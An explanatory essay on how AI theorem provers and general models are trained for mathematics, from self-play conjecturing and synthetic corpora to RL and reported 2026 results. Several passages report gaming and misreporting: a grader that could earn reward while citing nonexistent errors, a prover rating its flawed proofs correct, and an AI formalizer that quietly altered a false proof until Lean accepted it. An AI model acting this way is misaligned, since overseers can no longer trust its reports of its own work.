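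Their own system, LeanConjecturer, shows that a strong general model has a similar problem. They gave OpenAI's o3 theorems from 40 Mathlib files and asked for as many variations as possible, over up to 15 rounds. It wrote 12,289 statements, of which 10,950 were valid Lean. Only 4,130 of these were new, meaning Lean could not prove them immediately from one existing theorem or earlier conjecture. The other 62% or so of the valid statements were repeats or close to it, even though o3 worked from human theorems throughout. A standard automatic tactic failed to prove 3,776 of the new statements, some of which may be false.

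### A theory of growth and variety

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask when a conjecturer and a prover can keep expanding the set of known theorems. They represent mathematics as a graph whose nodes are theorems. An edge joins two theorems if every prover in a given class would succeed on them at nearly the same rate. The simplest conjecturer takes a random walk, moving from a theorem to one of its neighbours. The prover trains on the results, and the next step starts from there.

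Whether this works depends on how well connected the graph is. For any finite set of theorems A, let ∂A be the edges that lead out of the set, and let deg(A) be the number of edges at each theorem in A, added up. For the simple random walk, Chen and Li's condition is that some fixed number κ satisfies

κ × |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every finite set A. In other words, however much the prover knows, a minimum share of the connections must lead to something new.

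Suppose the theorems form an endless line, each with two neighbours. A block A of n theorems has deg(A) = 2n but only two edges leading out, one at each end. The ratio of deg(A) to edges leading out is n, which grows without limit, so no κ works. A prover that started with one theorem would know at most 2t + 1 theorems after t steps in both directions.

Now suppose that each theorem has three neighbours and the graph branches forever without loops. A connected block of n theorems has deg(A) = 3n and n + 2 edges leading out, so the condition always holds with κ = 3. The number of theorems within t steps of any given theorem is 3 × 2ᵗ − 2, or more than 3,000 after ten steps. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially whenever the condition holds and the share of training theorems that the prover fails to learn stays below 1/(2κ²), which is about 5.6%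 in this example.

The result depends on a condition that would be hard to check for real mathematics, because an edge depends on how every prover in a class would perform. The theory also assumes that the conjecturer can efficiently find a theorem's neighbours. Even if both assumptions hold, exponential growth may be worth little because, as Chen and Li point out, a prover could know a huge number of closely related theorems, such as ever more complicated sums.

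For this reason, they also measure variety by counting all the theorems within τ steps of something the prover can prove. On the endless line, with τ = 1, a prover that knows six theorems in a row has 8 theorems within one step, counting the six themselves, while one that knows six widely separated theorems has 18. The second prover could therefore reach many more new theorems with one further step of reasoning.

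A conjecturer needs a version of this measure that applies to its training theorems. Chen and Li start at a random training theorem, take τ random steps and look at how widely the possible endpoints are spread. If q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is the weight that the walk gives to x in the long run, their diversity measure is

1 / Σ q(x)²/π(x),

where the sum covers all theorems. If every weight is 1 and the walk is equally likely to end at any of N theorems, the sum is N × (1/N)² = 1/N and the diversity is N. The measure therefore behaves like an effective number of theorems, and it gives a lower bound on the size of the prover's neighbourhood. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses among the neighbours of each theorem to make the measure as large as possible, and estimates the necessary similarities with a trained network. Unlike STP's weighting, this doesn't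 need a human problem set as a model of variety.

### Model collapse and what a checker can prevent

The drift towards narrow topics is related to model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. For example, suppose a dataset contains one example of each of 1,000 kinds of theorem, and a model learns to produce every kind equally often. If its developers sample 1,000 new theorems and train the next model only on those, each kind has a 37% chance of being absent from the new training data, since (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Real networks generalize and may still produce some of the missing kinds, but rare material is the most likely to disappear.

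When models train on ordinary text written by earlier models, errors also accumulate, because the new models learn the earlier ones' mistakes. Formal mathematics largely avoids this, because a prover that trains only on proofs checked in Lean doesn't learn from false ones.

Proof checking keeps incorrect proofs out of the training data, but it does not preserve variety and can even speed up its loss. For example, a conjecturer might divide its statements equally between algebra and combinatorics, while the prover succeeds on 50% of the algebra and 5% of the combinatorics. If the next conjecturer trains on every proved statement, its training data contains ten times as much algebra as combinatorics. If it then generates statements in that proportion and the success rates stay the same, combinatorics makes up only about 1% of the next set of proved statements.

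STP helps prevent collapse by favoring conjectures with low success rates and by weighting them by topic. Dong and Ma also periodically retrain the original model on all the correct proofs found so far, because the model may otherwise forget skills from earlier stages. AlphaProof reserved 10% of every training batch for Mathlib. AlphaGeometry did not have this problem because its generator does not learn from its own output. With its safeguards, STP was still improving after about 50 rounds, which is some evidence that collapse is avoidable over that span but much weaker evidence that such a system could run indefinitely.

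### The closest test in programming

Unlike most of mathematics, programming has an engine that produces a correct answer to almost any problem the conjecturer generates. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a language model on tasks that the model generates itself. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. Python runs the program to check that the task is valid and later checks the solution.

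The task of finding the input uses the same shortcut as AlphaGeometry's generator. Python runs the program forwards to get an output, and the model then has to work backwards to the input.

One network both proposes and solves the tasks. It attempts each task several times, with an average success rate r. The proposer's reward is 1 − r, except that it is 0 when r is 0. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the model can only just solve, much like STP's rule, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer also sees some of its past tasks, with instructions to write something different.

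After this training, which used only programming tasks, the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. Across mathematics and coding, the method beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems by an average of 1.8 points. One version, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found concerning, and they call for work on safer training.

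The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this last stage. All these models had been pretrained, so they could read and write programs before they invented their first task. The starting model also made a large difference. The versions already specialized in code gained 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in code began 3.6 points behind its general counterpart and finished 0.7 points ahead. Self-generated tasks clearly improved these models, but much of the ability they built on probably came from human text and code.

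## What do general models take from human mathematical text?

Like Absolute Zero's models, the general models that now solve Putnam problems were first trained on human text. A deduction engine can produce millions of correct theorems, but its output doesn't indicate which ones are more important.

A textbook chapter on Euclid's theorem contains much more than the theorem. It might go on to ask whether infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Euclid's idea still works with a small change. Suppose p₁, …, pₖ are all the primes of this kind, and let N = 4p₁…pₖ − 1, which also leaves remainder 3. A product of primes that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so N must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. That factor can't be on the list, because it would then divide 1. The chapter might add that the same method fails for remainder 1, because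 a number such as 21 = 3 × 7 leaves remainder 1 although neither of its prime factors does. It might also mention Dirichlet's theorem, which covers both cases, and the open question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do.

A network trained to predict human mathematical text can learn definitions, the names and uses of theorems, proof strategies that carry over to new problems, and some sense of which questions mathematicians care about. AlphaGeometry's engine, by comparison, could express only facts about plane geometry. But human text contains errors that no program has detected, and it presumably covers school topics far more thoroughly than most research fields.

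### From web pages to a training corpus

The first large mathematical corpora for general models consisted mainly of human writing. In 2022, Google built Minerva by further training a general language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The OpenWebMath corpus followed in 2023. A year later, DeepSeek trained a classifier for its DeepSeekMath project, using OpenWebMath pages as examples, to find similar pages in Common Crawl.

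Such pages are hard to find. *Nemotron-CC-Math* puts mathematics at less than 1% of Common Crawl, and a classifier that processes the whole crawl must be fast and therefore fairly crude. Extracting the text can also damage the formulas. Stripping a page's formatting, for example, may turn 2ⁿ − 1 into 2n − 1. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA's developers avoided both problems by collecting the addresses of mathematical pages from earlier datasets, including OpenWebMath and MegaMath, and extracting the text again from the original pages in 98 snapshots of the crawl.

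More recent corpora contain much more machine-written text. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 346 billion tokens for a small model specialized for mathematics.

| Part of the corpus | Share | Tokens | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers | 46% | 159 billion | People and models |
| Textbook-style documents, lecture notes and dialogues | 19% | 66 billion | Models |
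| Filtered web pages | 35% | 121 billion | About 60% original pages, 40% rewritten by models |

Models therefore wrote at least 33% of this corpus, counting the synthetic documents (19%) and the rewritten web pages (14%). The share could be as high as 79%, depending on how many of the questions and answers are synthetic.

Models also helped to choose the sources. Prignano and colleagues had a language model check random documents from each source for clear logical or mathematical errors. For questions with answers, the model solved the question itself and compared its answer with the one given. The developers used the estimated error rates to decide which sources to include. They also removed text that was too similar to their test problems.

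The finished model, Limite, has only 1 billion parameters, but its developers report a score of 94% on the 2026 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. After pretraining alone, it scored about 3% when it answered without a long chain of reasoning. Most of the difference came from later training, which began with millions of filtered solutions. Prignano and colleagues warn that the model may be weak in knowledge of the literature and in formal proof. This suggests that solving contest problems takes much less stored knowledge than research does, although a model this small may also be unable to retain much of its training text.

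Larger general models also mix the two kinds of data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that mathematical web pages, augmented versions of those pages and synthetic solutions all improved scores on mathematics tests. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a synthetic collection for science and reasoning that includes mathematics, rewritten encyclopedia articles and competition-style problems. The main training phase used this collection five times, for a total of 1.35 trillion tokens. One pass is therefore about 270 billion tokens, twice the size of Nemotron-CC-Math.

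### Reinforcement learning on final answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a general model with RL on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program compares the final answer of each with the known one. In GRPO, a common version of this method, a solution with reward r gets the value

(r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for the same problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for each and 0 for the others, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the solutions with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

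This stage adds a great deal of model-generated mathematics. For example, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 competition problems. The model attempted each problem eight times in each of 20 passes through the set, producing about 1.2 million solutions. People had written the problems and supplied the answers, but the model learned from its own reasoning.

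Rewarding a model for a correct final answer can also reward faulty reasoning that reaches it. This method doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, because they have no final answer to check.

### Rewarding whole proofs

DeepSeek's developers replaced the answer check with a trained grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three language models. A prover writes proofs in ordinary language, a grader marks them, and a second grader checks the first one's criticisms.

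Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 human-written problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mainly olympiad and team-selection problems that require proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematical experts marked a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

The grader learned from these marks through RL. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and predicts the mark. If the expert gave s and the grader predicts s′, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it used the required format. It has no reference solution, so the method can in principle work on problems nobody has solved.

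This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that predicts 0.5 but reports a nonexistent algebra mistake still gets the full reward. To close the loophole, experts also marked a sample of the grader's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model to predict those marks. This model checks whether the faults in a report are real and whether they justify the proof's mark. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks for proofs were no less accurate.

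The prover's basic reward is the grader's mark for its proof. However, Shao and colleagues found that a prover asked to assess its own work tended to call it correct even when the grader could easily find mistakes. They therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the prover gives itself, and m is the quality of the self-assessment. If m is 1 throughout, the rewards are as follows.

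| Grader's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gains by admitting a mistake, but it gains more by fixing the mistake before it submits the proof.

As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, and the grader needs new examples to keep up. Marking these by hand became slow, so the developers automated it. The grader examines each new proof many times, and the second grader checks every report that finds a fault. If the second grader confirms enough of the reports with the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. The developers send unclear cases to experts or discard them. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts'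 judgement.

The finished model also grades its own proofs when it solves a hard problem. It starts with 64 proofs, writes 64 assessments of each, and revises the best ones until a proof passes all 64 assessments or 16 rounds are up. Experts who marked the proofs it produced this way gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

Unlike Lean's kernel, a trained grader can be wrong. If every assessment misses the same subtle error, the flawed proof gets full marks, and the next grader learns to accept similar ones. With a trained grader, though, nobody has to translate the problem into Lean, which was a serious obstacle for AlphaProof in combinatorics.

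Human mathematics enters DeepSeekMath-V2 through the pretrained model, the contest problems, the marking rules and the experts' marks. Models wrote the proofs it was trained on and, by the end, also marked them.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

RL clearly makes models better at mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. If it only improves reliability, pretraining sets the limit on what a general model can prove, and what the pretraining text contains matters even more.

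The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1% and k = 256, this is 92%. So pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 also counts most problems that it solves only occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one RL training run, the success rate on the training problems rose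 from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

With enough attempts, a model can guess a numerical answer, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The original model and the RL version had each solved 25 of these. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of the original model's problems and 23 of the RL version's, so guessing explains little of the result on that test. On a harder contest, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL version solved.

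Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved considerably more problems than its original version at every number of attempts tested. Model-generated text can therefore extend what a model can do, at least when a stronger model wrote it.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about RL. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that RL caused models to lose correct solutions to more questions than they gained. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong in its default answer but got right after RL. Before RL, the model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from a short RL run came from better answer formatting, although longer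 training also modestly improved reasoning.

### Evidence that it can

ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, provides contrary evidence. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites it for large improvements on synthetic reasoning tasks that the original models did very poorly on. Such tasks leave more room for improvement than the contest problems and school exercises that are common in the pretraining data.

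Chen and colleagues argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. One success in eight training attempts at a problem suggests a success rate of about 1/8. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise its contribution to pass@256, but it makes solutions more alike, which can reduce the model's chances on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the dataset raised average pass@1 on two tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

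During RL, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues then changed the training to ignore any problem that the model solved in at least half of its attempts and to give the most weight to problems it never solved.

| Test | Original, 1 attempt | Modified RL, 1 attempt | Original, 256 attempts | Ordinary RL, 256 attempts | Modified RL, 256 attempts |
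|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Modified RL largely avoided the loss, but the evidence for a gain at 256 attempts is weak. Three of the four results are within half a point of the original model's. The fourth, a 10-point gain on the AIME, is only three of 30 problems, and the researchers trained each version once. Going from 0 to 1 success on a problem in 256 attempts could also easily happen by chance. Chen and colleagues calculate that chance becomes an unlikely explanation only at five or more successes.

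### Changing pretraining and reinforcement learning separately

Experiments on existing models can't settle the dispute, because nobody outside the companies that trained them knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on computer-generated word problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to solve. For example, "A zoo has 3 lions and twice as many bears. How many animals does it have?" takes two, a multiplication and an addition.

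They pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, and applied RL to 200,000 problems of a chosen difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally. RL problems that were too easy or too hard gave little or no such gain.

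In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems, for instance from zoos to schools. During pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in the first setting, but only the simplest kind in the second. When the second setting made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL could not teach the model to solve longer problems there. At 1%, RL worked even for problems with 20 operations. The model seems to need some exposure to the basic ideas of a subject before RL can teach it to combine them into longer arguments.

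These experiments show that earlier exposure matters, but not that it has to come from human text, because no person wrote the problems. Their models are also tiny compared with current systems, and word problems are much simpler than research. In practice, human text is still the only source that covers the basic ideas of nearly every field of mathematics.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters worked less well on hard problems than first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original 50 billion narrowed the gap considerably. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, a model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. Pretraining makes the first successes more likely.

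These results help explain both sides of the dispute. RL mostly makes a model more reliable on familiar problems, but it can extend the model's abilities a little beyond them if the training problems are hard but not too hard. Repeating the process as the model improves might extend those abilities much further. AlphaProof may be an example, since its early networks could not match the final one even with far more search.

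Pass@k is also a practical measure for a prover that works in Lean. The kernel can identify one correct proof among 256 attempts, so a model that rarely succeeds is still useful, and losing variety in its attempts makes it less useful. Without a checker, someone has to find the correct attempt, so reliability on the first attempt matters more.

### How much human text is left?

Developers may eventually run short of new human text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the stock of public human text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If training sets keep growing at the current pace, language models will have used all of this text sometime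 between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train them on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

The estimate starts from the size of Google's index. Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet’s written knowledge by 2026* reports about 250 billion web pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens before any adjustment.

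Mathematics makes up only a small part of the usable stock of text. If its share is below 1%, as it is in Common Crawl, that is fewer than 3 trillion tokens. Existing collections are much smaller, and developers already train on them repeatedly. The German and English model went through Nemotron-CC-Math four times in its main training phase, and AlphaProof's network went through its pretraining text about 50 times. So new mathematical text seems to be scarce already, even though the general stock may last several more years.

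The shortage may, however, come late in the range. In *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (April 2024), Quach reported that the leader of the Epoch study did not expect companies to feel a real shortage until at least the end of the decade. The main training phase of the German and English model comes to about 23 trillion tokens, including repeats. That is consistent with this forecast, though the largest companies may use much more.

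Another reply is that models can write the missing text. A comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* describes a "soft consensus" at Epoch that computing power will limit progress more than data will, because of model-generated text and more efficient learning, but adds that this view rests more on intuition than on rigorous research. The results from Limite and AliceAI partly support this view for mathematics, where answers are easier to check than in most subjects. However, training on unchecked output risks model collapse.

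Future crawls will also be harder to interpret because AI systems now write some of the web. Publication dates could help separate pages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from later ones, but Pew Research Center found dates for only about 10% to 15% of the pages in each crawl sample. A developer who wants purely human mathematics may therefore have to rely increasingly on old snapshots of the web.

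## Which source of data has carried provers further?

Engine-generated theorems have taken provers to a high level in one field, olympiad geometry. General language models, which start from human text, have since produced proofs in most branches of mathematics, including a formally checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On that record, human text has carried provers much further. But these models also trained heavily on their own reasoning and used far more computing power, and their developers disclose too little to show how much each factor contributed.

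### The 2025 Olympiad

A year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 scored 28 of 42 points at the IMO, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as contestants do, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" beyond continued training of the company's general-purpose models.

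OpenAI ran this test itself, though three former IMO medallists graded the proofs independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 20%, under slightly stricter rules. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out that RL on long informal proofs needs more graders than anyone can hire. OpenAI did not explain how it solved this problem. It may have used a trained grader like DeepSeekMath-V2's.

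International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that Google DeepMind has also reached gold-medal level. Aristotle, which searches for proofs in Lean, has reached it too, so the 2025 contest is poor evidence that ordinary language works better than Lean. It does show that a general model could match specialized provers without having each problem translated into Lean and with little training aimed at olympiads.

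Scores on harder benchmarks are difficult to interpret for other reasons. FrontierMath's problems have answers that a program can check, so a model can score well without proving anything. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only after the company had set a record on it. Open problems are better evidence, because the training data can't include a published solution.

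### Ten open problems for $2,000

A language model first resolved a somewhat famous math problem in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The problem was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

In the summer, OpenAI announced results by an internal version of Astra, its next large model, on ten major problems in geometry, group theory, coding theory, combinatorics and the theory of computation. One concerns how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle with all its sides the same colour when every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, the number needed is six. Astra proved that this number grows faster than any exponential function of k.

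In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account that Astra found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. This figure excludes Astra's development and any failed attempts, and OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

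Two models already in use, Sol and Fable, later proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. Some of the apparent jump may therefore have come from asking the right question, although the people who asked Sol and Fable could already know that the problem was within reach.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it can, with a paper in ordinary language and a Lean proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalize and check it. The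 Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described the problem as "apparently" solved.

A valid Lean proof of a paper's theorem does not show that the paper's own argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a false proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are at least zero. At x = 0 this factorization gives −1, but p(0) = 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

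Similar differences appear in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes material. One lemma in the paper concerns an operator N, which differentiates a periodic function of two variables in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The paper's argument splits F into waves with frequencies k:

- Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by at most about |k|ᵐ.
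- Undoing N can multiply it by roughly another |k|.
- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave's size is at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.

Each wave therefore contributes at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative of F and gets 1/|k|⁴, so it proves a weaker bound. F has derivatives of every order, and the weaker bound was evidently enough for the final theorem.

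Their other example is a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean proof differs from the paper in both the inequality and the method. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof does not use.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute such differences to how an AI formalizes a proof. It revises the Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the paper. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. There is therefore better evidence for the theorem than for the paper's proof, which people still have to check line by line. Pairs of AI-written papers and Lean proofs may also be unreliable data for training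 a translator, because the two may not match.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic (Hindustan Times, 2026) and come from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed. If each group answers one problem, the groups cover about 9% of the problems. This is not the model's success rate, because OpenAI left out results it judged less significant and has not said which problems the model failed to solve.

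At first, 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) had Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42% of the main results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42% on 29 November, almost two months after the release. OpenAI may have added proofs after the first count, or the two figures may count different things.

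The first serious error, a wrong sign, was found within a day. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI withdrew all three, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs or clarify their conditions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects that most of the results will turn out to be correct or repairable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

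The manuscripts are also hard to read. Infobae quotes one mathematician as saying he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Another found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself. They found certain questions so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a general model is already generating its own problems, a task for which STP used a specially trained conjecturer.

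OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

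### Waves, algorithms and quantum fields

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a proof, in all dimensions, of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay tightly focused. According to OpenAI, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space an infinitely thin needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had previously proved the Kakeya conjecture only for three dimensions or fewer.

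The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a basic problem in computer science: deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or more than a million for n = 20. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis, the time for the hardest formulas must still grow like cⁿ, for some fixed c greater than 1. OpenAI's model produced a proof that no such c exists.

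OpenAI published both arguments in full. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that each had a Lean proof the day after the model found it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the group OpenAI asked to examine and explain the disproof includes the computer scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even if the disproof holds up under their review, it won't automatically lead to faster programs for practical tasks.

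The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem about it has two parts: to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part, but gave the material to a committee of five physicists and did not publish it. On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language.

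There is a dispute about what OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof achieves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that it establishes only "weak existence", which the official problem statement excludes. A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but establishes few of the limit's properties. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone". The two views are compatible, since a milestone need not meet the conditions for the prize.

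The committee had released the long proof by late November, along with material on two related theories. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the committee's assessments of those two theories highly incomplete and rejects OpenAI's claim to have completed the Standard Model of particle physics. The proposed theory lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model needs. Lean can't settle this kind of dispute, because the question is whether the formal statement describes the right physics.

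### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. It determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times as much code as Mathlib contains, rather than as a conventional paper.

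The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib already contained an expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust a translation by Alpöge or Claude. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, assuming that set theory is consistent.

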